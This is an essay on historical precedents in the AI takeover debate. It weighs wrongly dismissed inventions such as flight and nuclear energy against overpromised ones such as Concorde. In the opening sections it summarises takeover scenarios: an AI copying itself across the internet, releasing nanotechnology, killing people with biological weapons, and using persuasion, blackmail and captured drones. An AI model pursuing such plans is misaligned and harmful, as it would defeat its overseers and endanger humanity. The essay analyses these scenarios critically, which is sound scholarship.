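# Historical Precedents in the AI Takeover Debate: Wrong Dismissals and Unkept Promises

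## The takeover claim and why both sides turn to history

An AI takeover is one or more AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. This has not happened. Some researchers and writers think it likely enough to plan for, others think it fanciful, and both camps argue from the history of technology. People who fear a takeover cite experts who dismissed powered flight or nuclear energy shortly before others achieved them. Doubters cite inventions that enthusiasts promised but never delivered, and predicted catastrophes that never occurred.

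The two sides disagree most sharply about a fast takeover, in which a system improves itself far beyond its rivals and takes control within days to months. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lays out the reasoning that leads up to this claim in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. On this account, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, creating a feedback loop that speeds up progress. The loop will soon produce superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence will then transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity took decades. The takeover claim requires two further premises, that the system has goals its makers did not intend and that it can beat the people who try to stop it.

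Two published stories show what believers have in mind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine an AI that copies itself across the internet and builds robot factories. According to a blog post on the book by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2025), the AI then releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the earth in hours or days. The second story is "AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes, with some incredulity, one of its endings, in which an AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote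 the scenario, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

Many people who worry about AI make a weaker claim. According to Alexander's *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues only that machines will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this might be worth worrying about. Russell doesn't assume a very fast takeoff or swarms of nanobots.

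### The complaint about magic

Critics of the fast version often say that it doesn't explain how its most important steps would happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks put "magical thinking" on his list of seven sins of AI prediction, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reprinted. He complained that people keep telling him he does not understand how powerful artificial general intelligence will be, and said "that is not an argument". A commenter under Aaronson's post summarized every doom scenario he had met as "AI is indistinguishable from magic, we die". The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has made the same complaint more carefully. She argues that nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would carry out to build a machine smarter than us, because anyone who knew would have built one already. She concludes that there is no rational basis for concern.

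Pinker's objection is more substantive. He argues, in a passage quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and limited by knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be smarter again, and that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling just below human level. That is a good answer to doubts that machines will outthink people, but it doesn't show that a takeover would be fast, because a system that must run trials and build factories can go no faster than they allow. Aaronson, who now thinks governments should be far more cautious about AI, still suspects that the nanotechnology story overlooks such practical bottlenecks.

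Believers do explain why the details are missing. According to the Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2025) of Yudkowsky and Soares, a superintelligence would probably use persuasion, blackmail and captured drone swarms, but would combine them based on evidence too complex for a human mind. Spelling out the plan would therefore convince no one. This may well be true, but a sceptic has no way to check it, and it is very close to what Brooks refused to accept as an argument.

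### Two lessons from the past

Arguments about how an AI takeover could happen haven't settled the question, and there are no past AI takeovers to count, so people look at how similar claims have turned out.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers Hattiangadi with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He objects that her argument uses nothing specific to AI. If it were sound, we should ignore any technology that does not yet exist, and Einstein and Szilard would have been wrong to send the letter of August 1939 that alerted President Roosevelt to the prospect of nuclear weapons.

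The opposite lesson is that exciting forecasts mostly disappoint, as with fusion power, which its backers have been promising for decades. The Bayesian Investor reviewer, though alarmed about AI, thinks this expectation accounts for more than half of the scepticism about books like Yudkowsky and Soares's. He recommends starting from the assumption that "nothing ever happens", since most of what excites the news media turns out not to matter. The rule has made him money on the stock market, but it failed him badly with COVID, which followed a century of pandemics that had done less harm in the United States than alarmists predicted.

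Both lessons have many historical examples. Yudkowsky and Soares write that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) counters with Malthus's forecast of overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, but concedes that someone who keeps predicting doom can still be right.

### Outside view and inside view

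Forecasters have terms for this kind of reasoning. Suppose a student with homework due on Friday morning wants to know when she will finish. She can take the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case. She has two chapters to read, a thousand words to write and three free evenings, so she should be done by Wednesday. Or she can take the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. If she finished eight of her last ten assignments late on the night before the deadline, she should expect to finish this one late on Thursday, however sensible her plan looks. Those ten assignments are her reference class, the set of past cases she compares the new one to. The base rate is the share of the class that had the outcome in question, here eight in ten.

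The outside view tends to be more accurate here because her plan leaves out the cold she might catch and the chapter she might not understand, whereas the record of past assignments includes such delays. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains the terms with a case from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo (1993), in which a team wants to know how long it will take to design an academic curriculum. The team can examine the curriculum and its own members, or it can find out how long earlier teams took. People also use the two terms for other contrasts, such as private judgment against deference to others' opinions, so the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that everyone stop using them.

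Choosing a reference class is easy for the student because the eleventh assignment is much like the previous ten. But AI takeover could be classed with technologies that experts doubted, technologies that enthusiasts oversold, or predictions that the world will end, and these classes need not have the same base rate. Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own.

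### Clarke's two failures

The most quoted study of wrong dismissals is by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who opened *Profiles of the Future* (1962) with two chapters that sort failed prophecies into two kinds.

A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the conclusion that follows from them. Clarke's examples include failures to foresee powered flight, the electric light, long-range missiles and space travel. His best example is a calculation that Professor A. W. Bickerton published in 1926. To escape the earth's gravity, a projectile needs a speed of seven miles a second, which takes 15,180 calories per gram. Nitroglycerine holds fewer than 1,500 calories per gram. Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself out of the earth's gravity, let alone a load, and that a shot at the moon was basically impossible. His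 figures are sound, but the fuel does not have to escape. A rocket can burn it near the ground and give its energy to a small payload, so the tenfold shortfall means only that the fuel must weigh at least ten times as much as the payload. Kerosene with liquid oxygen also carries more energy than nitroglycerine, as the rocket pioneers Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had pointed out years before.

In a failure of imagination, a forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's first example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. Within decades, scientists proved him wrong by using the spectroscope to determine composition from light. The other main example is nuclear energy, since Rutherford had no way of knowing about uranium fission.

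Flight and nuclear energy, which people worried about AI often cite together, therefore fall on opposite sides of Clarke's line and would support different conclusions about AI. If doubt about takeover is a failure of nerve, the decisive facts are already available, and believers should be able to point to them, as Goddard could have pointed to his fuels in answer to Bickerton. If it is a failure of imagination, nobody can yet name the missing fact. That would excuse believers for not having a mechanism, but it would not be a reason to expect a takeover.

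In a thought experiment that bears on the complaint about magic, Clarke imagines telling a scientist in 1890 that two pieces of a certain metal, brought together suddenly, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal. The scientist would reply "That's magic, not science", and he could rule out every known source of energy. He would be wrong, so a claim can be true even when the best science of the day has no mechanism for it. Still, his reply would have been reasonable in 1890, and it would have been correct about most other claims of that sort.

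Clarke's examples don't sort as cleanly as he suggests. He calls failure of nerve a kind of cowardice, but he describes the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell as poorly informed. In 1941 Campbell calculated that a round trip to the moon would take a million tons of rocket for each pound of payload. The true figure was about one ton. Clarke explains that Campbell chose wasteful assumptions and had not consulted Goddard's paper, so he evidently lacked facts that were available to the field. In another of Clarke's examples, critics of the first locomotives warned that passengers would suffocate at thirty miles an hour. This was a false alarm about a machine that already worked, rather than a dismissal, and a doubter about AI takeover could fairly put it on the other list.

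Clarke based what is now called his First Law on cases like these. If a "distinguished but elderly scientist" says something is possible, he is almost certainly right; if he says it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". Clarke added that in physics, "elderly" means over thirty. Writers on AI still use the law. Alexander, half joking, applied it to Russell, who was 58 and had called superintelligent AI possible. The Bayesian Investor reviewer applied both halves to Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that readers should heed their warnings about what AI could do but distrust them when they rule out strategies for making it safe.

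### Refuting a rule and estimating a rate

The words "very probably" in Clarke's First Law are a claim about frequency, and his evidence for it is a list of times scientists were wrong. Two uses of precedent are easy to confuse here. People can cite a case to refute a general rule, which is counterexample use, or cite cases to show how likely something is, which is rate use.

One counterexample is enough to refute a rule. If Hattiangadi's principle is that nobody should worry about a technology whose workings are still unknown, the atomic bomb refutes it, and Häggström does not need a second example. Estimating how often dismissed technologies arrive anyway takes much more evidence. The rate is the number of dismissed technologies that arrived, divided by the number that experts dismissed. Clarke's chapters list some of the dismissed technologies that arrived, but not how many were dismissed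 in total. Twenty famous blunders could come from forty dismissals or from four thousand, which would make the rate one in two or one in two hundred. The "nothing ever happens" rule is also a claim about a rate, so it needs a count too.

Clarke records an early quarrel over this kind of argument. In 1935 P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, published a book on rockets that reminded readers that people had once thought flight impossible. The reviewer for *Nature* replied that such an analogy "may be misleading", and dismissed the whole scheme as impracticable. He was wrong about rockets but had a point about the analogy. Flight showed only that confident scientists can be mistaken, and the reason to believe in rockets was the published work of Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth.

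### Possibility, timing and effects

It also matters whether a precedent is evidence about something's possibility, timing, or effects.

In the introduction to *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that his only concern was "with what, not with when", and in a later foreword he stressed that his subject was the possible and not the probable. His own examples show that someone can be right about what is possible and wrong about when it will happen. The mathematician Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, and the British government gave him £17,000 to build a machine. He never finished it, because nobody could yet make the parts precisely enough. Fast automatic computers had to wait for the electronics of the 1940s, so anyone who backed Babbage was more than a century early. In a novel he wrote in 1947, Clarke put the first moon landing in 1978, nine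 years too late, and he did not foresee that people would then stop going.

The takeover claim is mainly about AI's effects, while the famous wrong dismissals are mostly about whether a device can work. A sceptic today can accept that machines will outthink people and still doubt that the change will be sudden or that the machines will end up in charge. Williams likewise separates AI's direction from its speed and scale. Clarke held that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it strongly enough. That may apply to superintelligence, which companies are spending heavily to build, but it hardly applies to a takeover, which by definition happens against human wishes. Leaded petrol is a closer precedent for a claim about effects than the aeroplane, because nobody doubted that the fuel would run an engine and the mistake was about what it would do to people.

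## Experts who dismissed flight and nuclear energy

Yudkowsky gave the argument from wrong dismissals its best-known form in a 2017 essay, which argues that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work a person can). The image comes from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it, even when they began to cough, while students who sat alone responded 75 per cent of the time. People in a group check whether anyone else looks worried before they act, and Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially safe. He thinks people are waiting for a similar signal about AI, and he uses history to argue that none will come.

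Yudkowsky claims that inventions very often still look decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who are about to produce them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. By Yudkowsky's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90 per cent confident uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he was running one. Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Outsiders are even less able to judge, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know. A confident statement that AI is far off is therefore weak evidence of when it will come. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that AI is near, since he grants that people also said "fifty years" when the invention really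 was fifty years away.

Russell had used the nuclear case three years earlier in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Brooks, who had suggested that worrying machines might be centuries away from the machines of the time. Russell replied that only hours can separate an authority's denial from the insight that overturns it, as happened with Rutherford and Szilard. He added that this does not prove AI will end the world, but he thinks concern is justified without proof, as long as there is a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal.

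In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell criticized a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, which had said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity," he wrote. This is an argument about precaution, and someone who thinks the invention unlikely could still accept it. In the same article, Russell ridicules an inference he had heard from other researchers, that because no machine has ever killed millions of people, none will. He does not argue that AI will arrive because aeroplanes did, which would be hard to reconcile with rejecting that inference.

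UnHerd's *AI's 1930s moment* (2025) draws a still more modest conclusion. It imagines an educated layperson in the early 1930s who hears from the radiochemist Frederick Soddy that the atom could power cities or blow them up, and from Rutherford that it could not. She lacks the knowledge to overrule either man, and the idea sounds like science fiction, since H. G. Wells had already put atomic bombs in a novel. Today she would likewise hear Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that AI might kill everyone, and their fellow pioneer Yann LeCun call the idea "preposterously ridiculous". The essay says the most likely outcome is that we don't all die, but concludes that she should be uncertain, and that uncertainty about whether a technology could destroy the world is reason enough to be somewhat afraid.

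Yudkowsky and Soares use the same cases to argue about dates. They point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, that Szilard could warn of atomic weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready for testing in six years. They write that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off, so governments have to act without a date. They also write that "we know" smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. The cases of Szilard and the Wrights have no bearing on that claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for separately.

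Most of these arguments need only counterexamples. Yudkowsky's "very often" is the exception because it is a claim about a rate, and he supports it with two cases he chose knowing how they ended. The other arguments depend on whether the famous people said what the retellings claim, and on exactly what they were denying.

### Flight before 1903

Many people once thought human flight was impossible. In a 1909 deposition reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright recalled that people had adopted flight as "the standard of impossibility" and would call something hopeless by saying that one might as well try to fly. The Washington Post wrote on Christmas Eve 1897 that "it is a fact that man can't fly", according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*.

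Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of his day, is the expert cited most often. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes him as declaring in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but gives no source. There is firm evidence of his view in a letter of December 1896, in which he declined to join the Aeronautical Society. He wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and expected no good results from the trials then under way. In 1902 he told an American newspaper that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. The popular quotation is blunter than his letter but roughly matches his opinion. The letter gives no argument for that opinion, however, so we can learn little from it about how a good physicist goes wrong.

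The American astronomer Simon Newcomb made two arguments against flying machines in magazine articles of 1901 and 1903. The first was that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its volume, and so its weight, by eight, but multiplies its wing area by only four. Each square foot of wing must then hold up twice as much. Newcomb added that small creatures can fly and large ones can't, and joked that the first successful flying machine would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. His second argument was about landing. He asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?", because speed alone keeps an aeroplane up and the pilot would fall once he slowed down.

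Newcomb's geometry is correct for exact copies, but it doesn't show that large machines can't fly. The lift on each square foot of wing grows with the square of the airspeed, so a machine doubled in every dimension can carry twice the load per square foot by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Builders also don't have to make exact copies. The Wrights' 1900 glider weighed 52 pounds and had 165 square feet of wing. Their 1901 glider, of the same general design, had 290 square feet. By Newcomb's rule it would have weighed about 121 pounds, but it weighed 98, because a wooden frame covered in cloth doesn't have to thicken in every direction as it grows. In testimony printed by American Heritage, Orville Wright recalled that in 1899 the brothers could see nothing in a bird that they couldn't build on a larger scale.

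The landing problem also had an answer, which was to bring the aeroplane down while it was still moving. In 1900 the Wrights had repeatedly landed their glider on sand at twenty miles an hour without injuring the pilot or damaging the glider. Wilbur described their work in a Chicago lecture in September 1901, and an engineering journal printed the lecture that December. In October 1903, two months before the first powered flight, Newcomb was still asking how the pilot would stop. He is the clearest case of what Clarke called a failure of nerve, since the facts he needed were already in print.

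The usual quotation from Newcomb, which Clarke reproduces, is more careful than its reputation suggests. Newcomb said that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical machine for flying long distances, but he allowed that a wholly new discovery might change this. He was still wrong, because the Wrights used spruce, muslin and a petrol engine, all of them known substances and known machinery. Clarke adds that when Newcomb heard of their success, he retreated to claiming that no aeroplane could carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

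The New York Times was just as wrong, though its October 1903 editorial, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", was partly a joke. Two days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac. The editorialist supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to make a flier of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand for one with no wings. Mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in one to ten million years, provided they could overcome "the existing relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials". Yudkowsky and Soares write that the newspaper "confidently asserted" a million years, but the number was mockery. The editorial's serious claim was much the same as Newcomb's, that no available material was both strong and light enough. If Anyone Builds It includes the full passage in a note and cites it in a warning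 about trusting the media, where it fits well. The passage is weak evidence about experts because the editorialist had no special knowledge of flight.

### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

Wilbur's remark is more useful to Yudkowsky than any of these, because in 1901 nobody knew more about gliding than Wilbur did. The remark exists in several versions. The "fifty years" comes from a speech Wilbur gave to the Aéro Club de France in Paris on November 5, 1908, as Aviation Quotations records. He said the episode had shocked him so much that he had refrained from all prediction ever since. In another account, which Mississippi State University reproduces on its history of invention pages, he had predicted "that men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered a larger figure, and Time later quoted Wilbur as saying outright that men would not fly for a thousand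 years. Yudkowsky used the fifty-year version in 2017, but he and Soares use the thousand-year version.

Every account of Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction about human flight dates from years later. His own two versions, that flight was fifty years away and that it would not come in his lifetime, roughly agree, since he was 34 at the time and would have been 84 fifty years later. The thousand-year version is probably a family exaggeration, so the fifty-year figure is the better example of how badly an insider can misjudge a date.

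The Wrights were discouraged because their new glider flew worse than the old one. They had made it larger and given its wings the deeper curve that Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, had used for his published tables of air pressure. Even after they flattened the wings, twisting them to correct a tilt sometimes did nothing or made the lower wing sink further. Wilbur concluded that much of the science he had relied on was false, and wrote later that the brothers had "considered our experiments a failure". Within weeks Orville was testing small curved surfaces in a crude wind tunnel made from an old starch box. The tests confirmed that the published figures contained errors, and the brothers began to replace them with their own.

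Wilbur was therefore at his most pessimistic just when he had found out what was wrong, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that how hard a problem feels to the people working on it is a bad guide to when it will be solved. But the engineer Octave Chanute, who had watched some of the same trials, told the brothers that their results were the best anyone had achieved, and urged them to go on because it would be a long time before anyone else came as near. So at least one man who was not doing the work could see signs of progress in 1901. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a bystander could not have known whether to believe Chanute or Wilbur. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than saying that progress looks the same to everyone until the end.

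### Rutherford's moonshine

At a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on September 11, 1933, Rutherford reviewed what physicists had learned from bombarding atoms. The newest results came from his own Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that fired protons at lithium. When a proton split a lithium nucleus, the fragments carried off about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the few hundred thousand the proton had brought in. But the nucleus is tiny and repels protons, so at best about one proton in a hundred million produced a split. The beam used millions of times more energy than the splitting released.

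The Times reported Rutherford's remarks the next day. In a passage quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, he says that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton supplied, but that over many reactions nobody could hope to gain energy "in this way". He called the method poor and inefficient, and said that anyone hoping to draw power from transforming atoms "was talking moonshine". The post calls this perfectly reasonable, and compares generating power from a proton beam to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. Europhysics News (2011) likewise calls the remark certainly true of a single reaction.

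That defence works for the first half of the passage, where the words "in this way" limit the claim to proton beams. The sentence about moonshine has no such limit. Neither does *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed only with the initials A. F., which summarises Rutherford as warning people who look for power in atomic transmutations that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". Rutherford had given a good reason why one method would fail, but he stated a conclusion about all of them. His talk also covered the neutron, which the same page of *Nature* describes as a very powerful weapon of research. The neutron would prove him wrong, because it has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it and no energy is needed to force it in.

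Newspapers then dropped the few qualifications Rutherford had made. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported in a single sentence, under the heading "A Theory Exploded", that the hopes of atomic power had been proved to be moonshine. It did not mention protons. The New York Herald Tribune's headline, as cited by Today in Science History, was "Atom Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". Ten days after its first notice, the Otago Daily Times printed a fuller account, *Beliefs Shattered* (1933), in which Rutherford leaves some room for doubt by adding that atoms are still mysterious and that scientists would probably have some idea of how they work within a few years.

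Rutherford may have been hiding what he thought about nuclear energy. The historian John Jenkin argued in a 2011 study of the speech that Rutherford was well aware that someone might harness it, especially with neutrons. On this reading, which Backreaction summarises, his later public denials were "a quite deliberate policy" to disguise and postpone the prospect of a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* offers some support, reporting that Rutherford understood the size of the energy store better than anyone and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. But Cockcroft, who had worked under him, recalled in *The Early Days of the Canadian and British Atomic Energy Projects* that Rutherford was sceptical throughout his Cavendish years about releasing the energy.

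Both accounts could be partly right, since a man can fear something he thinks unlikely. Jenkin has to infer Rutherford's private motive, while Cockcroft reports the opinion Rutherford expressed to a close colleague, though Rutherford might have deliberately hidden his real view from colleagues too. If Jenkin is right, the most famous wrong dismissal cited in the AI debate was never a sincere forecast. It would instead illustrate another worry about AI, that experts may reassure the public about dangers they take seriously in private.

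### From the chain reaction to the Chicago reactor

Szilard was in London and read the report in The Times. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) dates Szilard's idea of a chain reaction to September 12, when he was crossing a street near Russell Square. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would continue without a beam. Two neutrons would produce four, four would produce eight, and after eighty doublings there would be more neutrons than atoms in a pound of uranium. The gap that impresses Russell was short because Szilard was thinking about how Rutherford might be wrong.

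He did not know of any element that behaved this way. He took out a patent, tried one candidate after another and failed. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent secret. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finding barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Russell's "hours" covers only the time between Rutherford's denial and Szilard's idea of a chain reaction. The discovery that refuted Rutherford came more than five years after his denial, when Szilard had nearly given up on the idea.

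Rhodes's account of Fermi differs from Yudkowsky's. In Rhodes, Szilard asked the physicist I. I. Rabi early in 1939 to warn Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and that they should keep the possibility secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to see him together, he explained that there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and that perhaps someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means that they might die of it. Rhodes takes the story from Szilard, so it depends on Szilard's memory.

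Yudkowsky gets his "90% confidence that it was impossible" by subtracting Fermi's ten per cent from 100, which changes the meaning of the estimate. Fermi was estimating something that nobody had yet measured. On March 3 Szilard and a colleague found that uranium does give off neutrons when it splits, and Szilard went home with little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". Fermi's own experiments showed the same, and he went on to lead the work. Giving something a ten per cent chance isn't a mistake just because it happens, since one in ten such things should happen if the forecaster is well calibrated. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that power from fission was fifty years off, but he admits he has lost the citation, so the remark shouldn't count as evidence.

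Rhodes's version of the story is the better precedent for people who worry about AI. Fermi and Szilard disagreed less about the odds of a chain reaction than about how to respond to them. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while he himself thought it conservative to assume a chain reaction would work and take precautions. Rabi replied with the argument Russell later made about insurance, which holds even if no expert was wrong.

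The reactor took almost four years. Fermi's team stacked uranium and hundreds of tons of graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and on December 2, 1942, they drew out the control rods until each generation of neutrons was slightly larger than the last. The reactor produced about half a watt. According to Europhysics News, a reactor first produced electricity in 1951, eighteen years after Rutherford had warned people not to expect a source of power.

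### A sound argument about the wrong conditions

In May 1940, more than two years before the Chicago reactor, *Scientific American* published an article by J. Harrington titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". In a commentary of the same title, Anders Sandberg writes that he first checked whether the article was a modern forgery, because it seemed almost too good to be true given current talk about AI safety.

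Harrington was responding to public fear that the uranium physicists were splitting at Columbia might blow up New York. The sudden silence of German physicists had made people more nervous. He reassured them with a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. The first atoms to split released neutrons, which split a few more atoms, but the neutrons moved too fast to interact with many others, and the reaction died out. The French team cautioned that this might hold only under the conditions of their experiment. Harrington reported the caution but set it aside because most scientists thought the result "very likely true in general".

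The experiment and the physics were sound, but the results for the French arrangement of uranium did not apply to every arrangement, and engineers can choose a different one. Graphite slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily, which is how the Chicago reactor worked. A bomb-maker can instead choose a material, such as plutonium, in which fast neutrons can sustain a chain reaction. As Sandberg puts it, "the natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state".

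Sandberg argues that evidence that something fails under known conditions supports a claim of safety only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to new ones, or if the impossibility is relevant to the danger. Harrington's argument failed the first two conditions. Sandberg sees the same error in the argument that AI is too unreliable to improve itself or carry out a harmful plan, so any runaway process would die out. He implies that someone could find an AI equivalent of graphite or plutonium. The argument that language models will always make things up fails the third condition because, even if it is true, people also make things up and are still dangerous.

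The test also shows that the earlier critics went wrong by ruling out one approach and speaking as if they had ruled out all of them. Newcomb reasoned about enlarged copies of small flying machines, which is not what the Wrights built. Rutherford reasoned about proton beams, but Szilard thought of using neutrons.

Still, a gap in an argument for safety doesn't show that there is a danger. Readers in 1940 were right to want more than the French result, but Harrington's article left open the possibility that no moderator was good enough. Szilard and Fermi had reason to expect one because they had been discussing graphite since the summer of 1939. People who expect a fast takeover think AI systems that do AI research could play the moderator's role, but the history of uranium can't settle whether they're right.

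### The record after checking

| Speaker | What the record supports | Kind of dismissal | What retelling does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, 1896 and 1902 | No faith in flight except by balloon; no aeroplane would be practically successful | Practicality | Turns it into "impossible", with the date 1895 |
| Newcomb, 1901–1903 | No known materials, machinery or forces could give practical long-distance flight | Possibility, with known means | Often drops "known" and "practical" |
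| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Not for fifty years, or not in our lifetime | Date | Grows to a thousand years |
| New York Times, 1903 | One to ten million years, if materials improve | Possibility, put mockingly as a date | Drops the joke and the proviso |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Proton beams waste energy; hopes of atomic power are moonshine | Possibility | Keeps the moonshine and drops the beams |
| Fermi, 1939 | Ten per cent for neutrons and perhaps a chain reaction | Possibility, as a probability | Becomes 90 per cent sure it was impossible |
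| Harrington, 1940 | A reaction that died out in one experiment would very likely die out in general | Possibility | Little known, and quoted fairly |

Newcomb is the strongest example against trusting an expert who calls something impossible, since he was eminent, gave his reasons in public and was proved wrong within months. Harrington is nearly as strong an example, because he was reporting what he took to be the consensus. Rutherford's remark was still a mistake if he meant it, but a narrower one than the headlines suggested. These examples are enough to support Russell's point that a leading scientist's denial is not a guarantee. They are also enough to support the UnHerd essay, since a layperson in 1933 did face two informed men who disagreed, and the confident one was wrong.

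There is less evidence of experts misjudging dates than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. Wilbur Wright is the only one of the seven who accepted that the technology would come but badly misjudged when. Szilard is a better second example than Fermi, because he was ready to abandon his secret patent in the week of the discovery that would make it work. These cases show that the best-informed person alive can be wrong by decades, which is enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody can promise us plenty of time. But two cases are too few to show that this happens "very often".

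All seven were talking about whether or when a device would work. An early prediction about the effects of nuclear energy is closer to the takeover claim, but it came from Wells rather than the doubters. In the novel that Soddy's work inspired, written decades before atomic bombs existed, aircraft drop them on the great cities and destroy them. The survivors then set up a world government and live in peace. Wells correctly predicted the weapon, but the consequences he described have not followed so far.

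## Technologies that were promised and did not arrive

Doubters cite forecasters who were often as well qualified as Newcomb or Rutherford but who expected too much rather than too little. In 1959 the International Civil Aviation Organization reported that manufacturers generally agreed they could build a supersonic airliner by about 1965 to 1970, and added that it would "almost certainly" succeed the jets then in service. The manufacturers were right about the engineering. Concorde first flew in March 1969 and passed the speed of sound that October. But it burned three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747 and never made a profit. It stopped flying in 2003, and airliners today are no faster than they were in 1958.

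*Invention and Innovation*, by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil (2023), is a short history of inventions that failed. Novel Investor's notes on the book, published under the same title, quote it at length. In a passage that Medhora's *Necessity's Child* (2025) also quotes, Smil says he wants to remind people that generations of effort may bring an invention no closer to commercial use. He advises scepticism about any problem so hard that decades of perseverance and plentiful money don't guarantee a solution.

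This advice rests partly on arithmetic. Before a technology can change the world, it has to be physically possible, engineers have to make it reliable, somebody has to pay for it, and people have to prefer it to what they already use. A scenario may depend on many such steps. If it depends on seven, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working out once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has a 21 per cent chance of coming true.

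Technologies that fail often have convincing stories too. Suppose that 10 in every 100 promised technologies arrive, and that 9 of those 10 had a convincing story beforehand, but so did 54 of the 90 that failed. A convincing story would then raise the estimated chance of success only from 10 per cent to about 14, because just 9 of the 63 technologies with such stories arrived. Nobody has measured the real figures, but the argument depends only on failures often sounding convincing beforehand, and the historical cases are good evidence that they do.

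### Why forecasts run ahead

Brooks (2017) explains that forecasters expect too much too soon because they extend a trend without asking what drives it. Between 2003 and 2007, the memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. At that pace, a 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 held 256. Once a player could hold anyone's whole music collection, customers stopped paying for more memory.

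Forecasters also forget how long people keep old equipment. The last B-52 bombers were built in the early 1960s, and the US Air Force expects to fly B-52s until at least 2040. Brooks regularly sees factories running on decades-old computers, and even new factories use a control system introduced in 1968. He concludes that an AI could not simply take over the world's industry, because people will be rewiring machines by hand for decades.

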